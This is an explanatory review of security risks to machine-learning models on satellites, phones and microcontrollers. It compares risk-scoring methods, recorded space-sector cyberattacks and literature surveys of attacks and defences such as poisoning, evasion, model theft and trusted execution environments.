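The operator of a shared satellite has to run software that it did not write. AegisSat gives each customer a separate region of the reconfigurable logic, with its own memory addresses and connections. The prototype also used a tool to check whether circuits were malicious before loading them. The researchers did not test whether one customer could learn about another by measuring power use or timing.

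Other designs separate customers in software. *Trabant* (2025) describes a prototype that runs each customer's program in a container, a lightweight package that shares the host's operating system. Its developers acknowledge that containers have known security risks and suggest small virtual machines as a stronger but less efficient alternative. Isolation lets the operator treat a customer's program as untrusted, but the customer still has to trust the operator with its data and model.

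The operator must also protect the satellite itself. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) distinguishes the payload, which carries out the mission, from the bus, which supplies power, communications and control. It warns that an attacker who compromises the payload's software could reach the bus through the connection between the two. If customers' AI models run on the payload computer, the bus should accept only the requests the mission needs, such as sending a finished result to the ground.

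## Risk ratings and recorded incidents for satellites

Satellite operators cannot defend against every threat at once, and simulating one attack does not show which threats to deal with first. In *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, Shigol, Peled and colleagues (2026) tried to rank the threats by scoring each from 0 to 10. They adapted the method of *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), which rates attacks on any kind of machine-learning system.

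### How the method produces a score

Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about what the model does, what a particular attacker could reach, and how much each kind of failure would matter. A language model rewords the questions to suit the system. For satellites, Shigol and colleagues added questions about the orbit, the operator and where the model runs, and added published attacks on space systems to the method's database.

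The method first estimates how feasible each attack is. It assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each condition the attack needs, such as access to the training data, and multiplies these values together. It then takes the logarithms of the products and rescales them so that the easiest attack on that system gets 1 and the hardest gets 0.

Next, it looks up how often similar attacks succeeded in published experiments. If no experiment matches the system closely, it uses less similar ones and gives them less weight. Multiplying feasibility by success rate gives a likelihood, L. Some attacks can be digital or physical, and the method combines the two likelihoods as

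L = 1 − (1 − L₁)(1 − L₂).

If the digital version has a likelihood of 0.5 and the physical one 0.2, the combined likelihood, L, is 0.6. The final score, which has a maximum of 10, is 10 × L × I, where I is the impact. An impact of 0.9 would give a score of 5.4.

Shapira and colleagues write that I rises with the severity of the harm, but it falls in their printed formula, which is probably missing a "1 −". L is rescaled relative to the other attacks on the same system, so a score of 8 does not mean that an attack has an 80% chance of happening or succeeding.

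### What the scores show

Shigol and colleagues applied the method to five uses of machine learning, each taken from a published study. For each use, the table gives the average scores of the five highest-rated attacks, grouped by the kind of harm. A dash means no attack of that kind was in the top five.

| Case | What the model does | Where it runs | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
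| A | Chooses radio frequencies to avoid jamming | On board | 6.97 | 6.45 | – |
| B | Steers radio beams towards demand | On board | 9.03 | 8.64 | 8.73 |
| C | Allocates frequencies among beams | On board in the text, on the ground in the chart | 8.93 | – | – |
| D | Detects interference in radio signals | Ground | 8.34 | – | 8.41 |
| E | Detects faults from a satellite's health data | Not specified | 7.23 | 6.26 | 6.36 |

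Integrity attacks generally scored highest. The most common was a form of poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns to make particular mistakes. This form requires access to the model's decisions but not to its internal workings. It reached the top five in four of the cases, with an average score of 8.42. An evasion attack, which uses adversarial inputs and requires the same access, appeared in two cases and averaged 7.99.

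Some of the paper's statements do not match its own figures. The summary names anti-jamming and fault detection as especially vulnerable, but these two cases (A and E) have the lowest scores. In case D, attacks on privacy scored slightly higher than attacks on integrity. The text reports poisoning and evasion in all five cases, but the chart shows only one type of attack for case C.

The confusion over where case C runs also matters, because Shigol and colleagues treat a model on the ground as much easier to attack than one on a satellite.

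### Weights based on judgement

To reflect how exposed a model is, Shigol and colleagues assigned weights to three features of the mission.

| Feature | Weights, from most to least exposed |
|---|---|
| Location of the model | User equipment 1.0; ground systems 0.7; payload 0.4; bus 0.1 |
| Orbit | Low 1.0; medium 0.8; geostationary 0.7 |
| Operator | Private or research 0.8; commercial 0.5; government 0.2 |

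The order is plausible because, for example, attackers can buy a user terminal but cannot easily reach a satellite's bus. The numbers are the researchers' judgements, as they acknowledge, and nobody has measured whether a payload is four times as exposed as a bus. The gap may be much smaller on satellites whose flight software runs every application in one shared region of memory, as NASA's cFS does.

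The paper does not explain where the weights enter the calculation. If the payload's 0.4 multiplied the final score, no attack on a payload could score above 4, yet the on-board beam-steering model in case B averages about 9. The weights might instead multiply the feasibility of every attack on a system, but then the rescaling would largely cancel them out. For example, three attacks with feasibilities of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 have evenly spaced logarithms, so they rescale to 1, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying all three feasibilities by 0.4 shifts the logarithms equally, so the rescaled values stay the same. The weights may therefore have little effect on the published scores.

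Shigol and colleagues tested whether the weights affected their conclusions. In one version they lowered the geostationary weight to 0.4, which widened the difference between orbits, and in another they raised it to 0.9, which narrowed the difference. The scores changed, but integrity attacks such as poisoning stayed at the top of the ranking.

This only weakly supports the ranking. The paper gives no table of results, and its only examples concern orbit, not location or operator. A satellite's orbit is also the same for every attack on it, so changing the orbit weight should raise or lower all the scores together and leave their order much the same. Changing the estimates for individual attacks, such as how easily someone could alter the training data, would be a harder test.

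### How much an operator can rely on the ranking

Most of the five cases exist only as research. Shigol and colleagues note that beam hopping, which includes B and C, had not yet used machine learning in orbit, and that anti-jamming models were still experimental. The questionnaire's questions about how a system is protected are hard to answer when the system has not been built.

The original method was better tested. Shapira and colleagues applied it to six real systems, whose developers and researchers answered the questions and then said whether they agreed with the top threats. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning also reviewed the results and rated their overall accuracy at 9 out of 10. The rankings therefore seemed reasonable to experts, but this does not show that they predicted attacks. The three highest scores for one of the six, a beam-hopping system, were 7.389, 6.41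 and 6.35. The averages of about 9 for cases B and C come from different systems and an expanded database, so they do not show that the danger has grown.

A language model extracted the success rates from published papers, and when the researchers checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. More than 80% of the records in the original database concerned integrity attacks and only 4% concerned availability. The availability scores therefore rest on much less evidence, but the imbalance does not automatically raise the integrity scores, because the method averages success rates instead of counting attacks. Researchers also tend to publish attacks that work, so the rates are probably too high for a typical attempt.

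The ratings cover only attacks that work through a model's data, inputs and outputs, so they leave out code-execution flaws in inference engines. An operator who used only these ratings could spend heavily on protecting the training data while running an engine with a known flaw.

Shigol and colleagues conclude that poisoning and evasion are feasible threats, not just theoretical ones, because both appear frequently in their results. The scores cannot establish this, because they combine assumptions about access with results from other systems. They are more useful as a list of questions to ask about a particular satellite. Poisoning, for example, requires a way into the training process. If engineers train a model once on the ground and never retrain it, they can concentrate on protecting the original data and the finished model file. If the model keeps learning in orbit, they must also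 check the new data.

The paper's recommended protections do not depend on the exact scores. It recommends that operators verify where data come from before retraining a model, and keep earlier versions so that they can undo a bad update. It also suggests comparing the results of on-board inference with those of the same model on the ground. For essential functions such as power management, it recommends that the satellite be able to fall back on simple fixed rules if the model does not work correctly.

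### Assessments without scores

*Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis* (Weber and Franke, 2024), from the same workshop series two years earlier, lists 16 risks without scoring them: nine to integrity, four to availability and three to confidentiality. Weber and Franke, who work for the space company Telespazio Germany, considered six uses of AI, from planning missions to classifying satellite images.

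This analysis also emphasizes integrity, but a count of risks depends partly on how the analysts divided them. For instance, Weber and Franke list false sensor data that hide a fault separately from false data that indicate a nonexistent one.

The two assessments differ more over who the attacker is likely to be. Shigol and colleagues associate poisoning with commercial competitors who want a rival's system to perform worse. Weber and Franke consider a compromised insider the most likely source of poisoned mission data, because an outsider would find it easier to recruit an employee than to break in. They name insiders as a likely source of 11 of the 16 risks. Neither paper supports its view with actual cases, but the difference affects what an operator should do, because strong protection against outsiders does little to stop an employee who already has access to the training data. Weber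 and Franke recommend storing hashes of the data where the people who handle it cannot change them, and checking the hashes before training begins.

They also include accidents. An employee might delete the training data or save it in a format the software cannot read, and either mistake could delay a project as much as sabotage. The scores in the later paper cover only deliberate attacks.

Weber and Franke describe one attack that Salkield and colleagues had already demonstrated in Firefly. They used affordable radio equipment to send a ground station altered sensor data in place of data from two NASA satellites. Such data could make NASA's fire-monitoring system miss real fires or report false ones. The attack affects the radio link and the processing on the ground, not the satellite itself. Comparing data from several ground stations could expose it, because the attacker would have to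 deceive all of them in the same way.

When Weber and Franke wrote, two standard catalogues of attack techniques, MITRE's ATT&CK and ESA's SPACE-SHIELD, contained no techniques specific to AI. A third, SPARTA, which catalogues attacks on spacecraft, explicitly covered only two kinds of attack on AI, poisoned training data and false sensor readings. *Space Threat Landscape* (2025), by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, assesses threats to commercial satellites from development to decommissioning. Shigol and colleagues drew on it for their weights.

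### Central or distributed AI

*Centralized vs. Decentralized Security for Space AI Systems* (2025), by Schmitt and Lacoste of the telecoms company Orange, compares three ways of using AI to detect and respond to attacks on a group of satellites. In a centralised design, the satellites send their data to one model on the ground, which sends back instructions. In a distributed design, engineers train the model on the ground and upload it to the satellites, which run it. In a federated design, each satellite also trains its own copy and shares only the resulting changes, which the system combines into a common model.

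Schmitt and Lacoste simulated the centralised and federated designs with a small image-recognition model. With one satellite, the centralised design took about 126 milliseconds to respond, including 124 for the signal to travel to the ground and back. With 100 satellites, it took 139 to 225 milliseconds, depending on how many requests the ground computer could handle at once. On-board inference in the federated design took about 24 milliseconds however many satellites there were, but training was slower.

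They expect the federated design to be more secure as well as faster, but they base the security claim on the design alone. They measured only accuracy and speed, and attacked none of the systems. Keeping raw data on each satellite gives an eavesdropper less to intercept, but an attacker could poison the common model through any satellite that contributes to it. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) points out that malicious changes can look like honest ones that arrived late, and late updates are normal when satellites have only brief contact with one another. A federated system therefore needs a way to check each contribution without overloading the satellites' small computers.

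Practical tests could eventually replace some of these judgements. ESA has funded a series of competitions on secure and explainable AI for space operations. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) describes the first.

### What attackers have done so far

Recorded attacks on the space sector have mostly affected ground systems. The best-known attack, on Viasat's KA-SAT network in 2022, came through ground systems. It disrupted more than 40,000 user terminals across Europe and impaired military and emergency communications, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why cyber resilience in space is essential for economic security* (2025). The Forum's *Securing space tech* (2025) reports that Poland's space agency had to disconnect its network from the internet in March 2025 to contain a breach.

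Clémence Poirier, a researcher at ETH Zurich, searched hundreds of Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources for cyberattacks on the space sector. In *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, Poirier (2026) counted 407 operations during the year. None reached a satellite in orbit, according to *407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite* (Maldonado, 2026), a news report on the research.

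Poirier's total is probably not directly comparable with the figure of just over 100 incidents between 1957 and the early 2020s that Gibson (2026) reports in *Space systems become targets and tools for cyberattacks*. The older figure covers incidents that targeted space systems, while Poirier's research includes operations against space companies and agencies, which can include knocking a website offline or leaking staff data.

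Poirier found a similar pattern in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel that began in February 2026. In Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026), she identifies at least 25 operations against the space sector in the first two months. Satellites in orbit appeared to be unaffected, and the attackers always got in through ground systems or ordinary office networks. Poirier considers 25 an undercount, but she also warns that attackers exaggerate. A group called Mobir said it had disrupted the network of the Saudi satellite operator Arabsat but offered no details. It also said it had deleted data from the Emirati company Space42, and provided a video that gave this claim some support.

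Other attacks take years to confirm. Ukrainian hackers broke into the Russian satellite operator Dozor-Teleport in 2023, but the group responsible acknowledged it only in August 2025, according to Via Satellite's *10 Defining Moments in Cybersecurity and Space in 2025*. A count made soon after an attack can therefore omit it or list the wrong culprit.

Researchers have had more success attacking satellites in orbit when they had permission. Shigol and colleagues cite an authorised demonstration on OPS-SAT, an experimental ESA satellite, as an example of an attack through a hosted payload (equipment or software that a satellite carries for someone else). The demonstration supports the concern about satellites that run customers' programs, but it does not show how easily a criminal could gain the same initial access.

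A search of news reports found no confirmed attack on AI running aboard a satellite as of December 2026. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the search was brief, few satellites have carried AI for long, and an operator might mistake a tampered model for a faulty one or keep the discovery private. Attackers also have easier options than hacking a satellite, which Poirier describes as complex and tedious. Poirier notes that a missile strike in March 2026 destroyed ground stations in Israel belonging to the satellite company SES.

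The incidents fit the order of the location weights, in which user equipment and ground systems rank as the most exposed. They do not confirm the high scores for poisoning and evasion, because none of the attacks described here used either method. Attackers are still most likely to reach on-board AI through the ground computers that prepare uploads, which requires no knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

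## What surveys say about prevalence and mitigation

Too few attacks on AI models running on devices have been publicly reported to estimate how common each kind is. Some surveys of the research literature count papers about each type of attack, which is different from counting the attacks themselves. The most systematic count comes from Tsiatsikas and colleagues, who explain how they found and selected the papers they counted.

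### How the review chose its papers

Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for journal articles and conference papers from January 2019 to December 2025. A search for attacks returned 192 records and a search for defences returned 80, leaving 260 after duplicates were removed. The researchers rejected 170 after reading the titles and abstracts and another 29 after reading the full text, which left 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences, 61 in total.

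The introduction to the May 2026 version gives the total as 71, probably because it includes the ten earlier surveys that the review also discusses. The counts cover only the 61 papers.

A few of the survey's entries are doubtful. Its rules exclude papers on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model, but one of the two attack papers on data privacy is about federated learning. The rules also exclude early versions of other papers, but two of the papers on adversarial inputs have the same six authors and very similar titles, so one may be an early version of the other. Among the defences, the entry for the SecureDL system cites *Mind Your Weight(s)*, the study that measured how many phone apps leave their models exposed. With only 17 attack papers, one wrong entry shifts a category's share by about six percentage points.

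### Which attacks researchers write about

The table shows how the papers divide by type of attack. "Intellectual property" means copying or reconstructing a model, "physical" covers side channels and other attacks on hardware, and "integrity" covers tampering and backdoors.

| Type of attack | Attack papers | Share of the 17 | Defence papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | 6 | 35% | 0 |
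| Intellectual property | 4 | 24% | 27 |
| Physical | 2 | 12% | 3 |
| Data privacy | 2 | 12% | 10 |
| Integrity | 2 | 12% | 3 |
| Availability | 1 | 6% | 0 |

The main finding is that attack papers and defence papers focus on different threats. Adversarial inputs are the most common subject of attack papers, but none of the defence papers addresses them. Many more papers cover defences against model theft than attacks that steal models. Tsiatsikas and colleagues give the share of defences aimed at theft as "half" in their summary and "around two thirds" in their conclusion, but their count is 27 of 44, or 61%. The entries in their defence column add up to 43, so one paper is missing from it.

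The attack shares also depend on how the researchers sorted the papers. They put each paper under its main technique, so a tool that converts a phone's model back into an editable form counts as an attack on intellectual property, even though its purpose is to make adversarial inputs more effective. Huang, Zheng and colleagues class that tool as an adversarial attack, along with the attack that alters an app's image-processing code, which the other review counts under integrity. Counting both papers as adversarial attacks would raise the adversarial share from 35% to 47%.

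### Why these shares do not measure prevalence

The prevalence of an attack is how often it happens or how many devices it affects. A count of papers measures only how often researchers found something new to publish.

If thieves copied 10,000 models next year by unpacking apps, and nobody used an adversarial input outside a laboratory, a review of the year's papers might still find far more about adversarial inputs than about theft. The thefts would probably lead to few papers because researchers showed in 2019 that this method works, while each new way of altering pictures could still be published.

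The review also counts each paper equally, whatever its scale. A study of about 210,000 Android packages counts the same as an experiment that extracts a model's architecture from a cache. The Android study gives some idea of how many models are exposed, but the review's shares do not reflect that.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues also infer a recent rise in interest, because 8 of the 17 attack papers date from 2024. However, none dates from 2025, although their search covered the whole year. Researchers did publish attacks in 2025, including ArrowMatch, which recovers disguised weights, and TPUXtract, which identifies models from a chip's emissions. The lack of 2025 papers therefore reflects the search more than the amount of research published, and 17 papers are too few to show a trend.

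The review's summary of success rates is also a poor guide to risk. The review concludes that every category contains at least one attack that is 93% effective or more, but its figure for availability is an increase in battery use of at most 21%. The percentages in the other categories also measure different things, such as the share of architectures identified or the share of apps that ran with an altered model.

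### What the search could not find

The search returned only papers that used at least one of five phrases in the title, abstract or keywords: "on-device inference", "edge inference", "on-device model", "mobile AI" or "TinyML" (machine learning on microcontrollers). It may have missed papers about attacks on a particular chip, since these may name the chip and use none of the five phrases.

This may explain why the physical category has only two papers. Both rely on timings that software on the device can collect, not on measurements of power use or electromagnetic emissions. Huang, Zheng and colleagues list a 2024 attack by Liu and Wang that infers a model's architecture from the device's power use. That paper's title refers to "on-device deep learning", which is close to the search phrases but matches none of them. The 2019 experiments by Batina and colleagues on microcontrollers are also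 missing from the 17 papers, although they fall within the review's dates.

The review barely covers code-execution flaws. Its search terms for attacks included "backdoor" and "side channel", among others, but not "vulnerability", "memory corruption" or "buffer overflow". A paper about malicious model files could still have matched the general word "attack", but only if it also used one of the five phrases. The search also left out sources such as CVE records, developers' advisories and talks at hacking conferences, where most of these flaws first become public.

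The review's list of attacks includes "integer overflow", by which it means calculations in 8-bit models that exceed the available range. This is unrelated to the errors that let a malicious file overwrite memory in engines such as llama.cpp.

The other recent surveys do not fill this gap. Huang, Zheng and colleagues exclude general app vulnerabilities unless they directly involve on-device inference, and their survey has no category for flaws in the inference engine. A company that relied only on these surveys to plan its defences might not think to update its engine.

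### Are there really no defences against adversarial inputs?

The finding that no defence paper addresses adversarial inputs is too strong. Tsiatsikas and colleagues themselves describe one of the 44 defences, FakeNN, as protecting against both theft and adversarial attacks, but their table lists it only under theft. Huang, Zheng and colleagues credit three of the obfuscation tools with hindering adversarial attacks, since an attacker who cannot read a model finds it harder to calculate how to fool it. This protection is indirect and disappears once someone recovers the model.

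Huckelberry and colleagues describe tests by Costa and Pinto of six direct defences on quantised models for microcontrollers. Four changed how the model was trained, and two cleaned up its inputs. Two forms of adversarial training worked best. The review's 44 defence papers do not include this work.

However, the broader imbalance seems real. Huang, Zheng and colleagues list 26 defences for phones in their own table. They credit all 26 with protecting against theft, but only one, MMGuard, with protecting against changes to the model, and none with protecting against attacks that drain the battery. Two surveys with different methods therefore both show that researchers have concentrated on protecting the owner's property and done much less to ensure that users get correct answers.

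### The same attacks, judged by access

Tsiatsikas and colleagues, who look mainly at how often attacks succeeded in experiments, conclude that the threats to on-device AI are "broad and practically exploitable". Huang, Zheng and colleagues, who consider what an attacker would need outside the laboratory, are more cautious, although 10 of the 17 attack papers also appear in their table.

Their survey sets out five open problems, one for each type of attack:

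- Adversarial inputs require control over what the victim's phone receives, or a modified app that the victim installs.
- Backdoors are hard to add discreetly after release, because phone engines load models in a read-only form that cannot be retrained.
- Attackers who rewrite weights must find the few that matter among a very large number, without harming the model's ordinary performance.
- Thieves may find the model file but fail to recover a usable model, because developers use their own encryption and file formats.
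- Battery-draining attacks work on some chips but not on others.

These are judgements based on reading the experiments, and nobody has measured how often each obstacle stops an attacker. They are still more useful than success rates for assessing a particular product. For example, the first obstacle hardly protects a bank's identity check, which a customer may want to cheat, but it substantially protects a translation app, whose users have no reason to sabotage it.

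The survey adds four open problems with defences. Three are weaknesses in obfuscation, app-specific keys and watermarks that a determined phone owner or thief can exploit. The fourth is that TEEs need matching support from model formats, engines, operator libraries and accelerators. Phone makers have not yet agreed on a standard way to provide this support, so a developer cannot simply switch on protected inference for any model. This may limit the use of TEEs more than the delays measured in experiments.

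### Why many standard defences do not fit microcontrollers

Huckelberry and colleagues counted about 347 publications on models, hardware and software for TinyML from 2015 to 2023, but only nine on its security. Many of those nine used TinyML to protect other systems instead of studying attacks on TinyML. Researchers have studied the subject little, so the low count is not evidence that attacks on microcontrollers are rare.

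The survey rates the severity of 11 attacks with CVSS. Attacks on model updates and on messages between the device and its server score highest, at 7.5, because they can work over a nearby network. All four attacks on the model itself (adversarial inputs, extraction through queries, backdoors and reconstruction of training data) score 4.2, because the researchers assume they require physical access and considerable skill.

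The survey's rating for an attacker who intercepts and changes messages looks wrong. The survey lists a high impact on confidentiality and integrity but none on availability. With those inputs, the standard formula gives 6.8 ("medium"), not the survey's 7.5 ("high"). The score for model updates is correct, so the update channel still ranks first.

None of the 17 attack papers in the 2026 review is about updates. The most common subject among those papers, adversarial inputs, has the lowest severity score in the microcontroller survey, 4.2. Paper counts are therefore a poor basis for setting priorities, though the severity scores also depend on assumptions. For instance, an attacker can change the scene in front of a sensor without touching the device, so 4.2 may be too low for a camera in a public place.

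Memory is the main limit on defences. Huckelberry and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises spoken keywords on a chip with 320 KB of working memory and 1 MB of storage. The model leaves about 102 KB of memory and 312 KB of storage free. Mbed TLS, a compact version of the software that encrypts ordinary web connections, takes up 45 to 300 KB of storage, plus 40 KB for the networking software it needs. The total is 85 to 340 KB, so the largest version would not fit.

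The survey therefore concludes that such connections may be difficult or impossible on these devices, and calls for measurements. Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise this more firmly, calling the protection computationally infeasible. A manufacturer should test the smallest version on its own chip before ruling the protection out.

Masking, which hides the link between power use and secret numbers, required more than seven times as many processor cycles and eleven times as much memory in the worst case that Huckelberry and colleagues cite. Those figures come from protecting encryption, and a neural network has far more calculations to protect.

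Other defences fit easily on these devices. An AES encryption library can take up less than 1 KB, and a method for agreeing on a shared key just over 1 KB. RIOT-ML, an operating system adapted for these devices, can check signed updates with about 55 KB of storage, including its networking and cryptographic software. The survey contrasts this with an update system that relied only on a checksum. A checksum reveals accidental changes during transmission, but an attacker can calculate a matching checksum for a false update.

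Built-in memory locks are less dependable on the smallest chips. On some that the survey examined, the lock against overwriting covers at most 4 KB of storage, too little for most models. Buyers should check how much memory a lock covers as well as whether the chip has one.

### When devices also train the model

Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Security and Safety of Edge AI*, define the edge much more broadly, from wearable gadgets to small data centres in factories. Their survey has no paper counts or severity scores. It covers training as well as inference, and they consider attacks during training especially important.

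The survey cites an experiment in which one compromised participant corrupted a shared model in a single round of training. The system could defend against this by inspecting each contribution, but contributions can reveal the data they came from, so participants may want to encrypt them, which prevents inspection. Differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individual records, still allows some inspection, but noise strong enough to give good privacy can make the model noticeably less accurate.

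These problems do not arise on a device that only runs a finished model.

Wingarz and colleagues also include harm that a model can cause without an attacker, such as biased answers or dangerous advice. In the cloud, companies often reduce these risks by filtering the model's inputs and outputs. On a device the company does not control, the owner can remove the filters or weaken the model's safeguards by retraining it. None of the 61 papers in the 2026 review deals with this kind of safety, so readers should check what each survey means by "security" or "safety" before comparing them.

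### Several surveys that each claim to be first

Huckelberry and colleagues called their paper the first thorough survey of threats to TinyML. Tsiatsikas and colleagues called theirs the first comprehensive review of threats and defences for on-device inference. Two months later, Huang, Zheng and colleagues made the same claim for their review of threats and defences for AI on phones.

The first and third claims are narrow enough to be compatible. The claim about on-device inference is harder to accept, because Isakov and colleagues surveyed attacks and defences for neural networks on edge devices in 2019, and focused mainly on trained models. The 2026 review does not list that survey among earlier ones, although its search period starts in 2019. It also omits the survey by Wingarz and colleagues. The phone survey's comparison with earlier work does not include the 2026 review.

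The omissions matter more to someone who has to protect a device than which survey came first. They show that each group found only part of the literature, even when looking for other surveys, which are easy to recognise.

The field has changed since the 2019 survey, in which Isakov and colleagues described it as "in its infancy". They sorted attacks by the attacker's goal and level of access, from sending ordinary queries to opening the chip. They expected attacks on availability to work only against models whose running time depends on the input, because an ordinary network does the same calculations every time. Four years later, researchers slowed down ordinary image models on phones by exploiting accelerators that skip zeros. Research now covers language models too, and five of the defence papers from 2024 and 2025 are about protecting them.

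### Where the advice agrees and where it depends on the device

The surveys agree that no single protection is enough. Huang, Zheng and colleagues argue that safeguards for inputs, model files and running computations have to work together, and Huckelberry and colleagues warn against treating a chip's built-in protections as a complete solution.

They also favour doing as much of the defensive work as possible before a model reaches the device, for example through adversarial training or by removing suspicious parts of the network. Defences that examine every input are harder to fit on the device. Costa and Pinto tested one that cleans each picture with a second neural network, which Huckelberry and colleagues say a microcontroller cannot run. Tsiatsikas and colleagues suggest using automated design tools to find small networks that both resist attacks and run efficiently.

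The variety of hardware is another shared concern. A protection built for one phone or chip often does not work on another, so several surveys call for common standards. Until those exist, a manufacturer that sells many device models may have to test its protections separately on each.

The surveys differ most in their advice on TEEs. Three of the five types of defence in the 2026 review are built around TEEs, and these three account for 28 of its 44 papers. Huckelberry and colleagues, however, point out that the smallest Arm microcontrollers do not have TrustZone. The two positions are compatible, because the 2026 review covered mostly phones and larger devices, while Huckelberry and colleagues studied chips with a few hundred kilobytes of memory. The amount of research on TEEs therefore does not show whether they suit a particular sensor.

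The attacker also differs between surveys. On phones, the attacker is often the owner, who has plenty of time to take the app apart. On a sensor, it is a stranger who can reach the device or its radio link, and in shared training it is one of the participants.

None of these surveys is about spacecraft, so satellite operators have to choose the advice that fits their hardware and how they use it. The research on phones is partly relevant because many small satellites have processors with TrustZone, although few attackers could get physical access to a satellite. The microcontroller survey's emphasis on signed updates applies to every satellite that accepts new software by radio. The advice on inspecting contributions to a shared model applies only to satellites that train a model together.
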